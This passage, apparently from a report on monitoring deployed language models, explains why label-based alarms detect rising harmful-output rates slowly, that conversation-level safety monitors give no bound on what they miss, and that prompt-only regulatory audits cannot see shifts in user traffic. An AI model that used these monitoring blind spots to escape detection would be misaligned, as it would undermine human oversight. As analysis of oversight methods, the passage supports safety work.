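The fixed items also can't show whether the judge misses harm in new kinds of input, because it would still score them as before. Detecting that failure requires human labels on current traffic.

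### Harm before the alarm

Labels take time and money. A developer who labels 1,000 outputs a day needs about 84 days on average to detect that the harmful-output rate has doubled to 0.02%. If the model produces 10 million outputs a day, users will have received about 168,000 harmful ones by then. Some labels also arrive late, for instance when an investigation is needed to establish that an answer helped someone commit a crime. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method remains valid with delayed labels, but it raises the alarm later.

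Such an alarm is little help for very severe harms. If one output in 10 million is catastrophic, about 84 will occur in those 84 days, yet the 84,000 labeled outputs have less than a 1% chance of including one. To interrupt such harm, a developer needs a monitor on every conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) evaluates monitors that raise an alarm partway through a conversation, and reports how many safe conversations they flag and how far an unsafe one gets before the alarm. Such a monitor can stop a harmful conversation that it detects, but it doesn't provide a bound on how many it misses.

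Regulators and outside researchers seldom see the traffic. Richter and colleagues designed their audit for a regulator who can only send prompts to the model. Such a regulator can learn that the model has changed since certification, but the audit's results will stay the same if only the users change.
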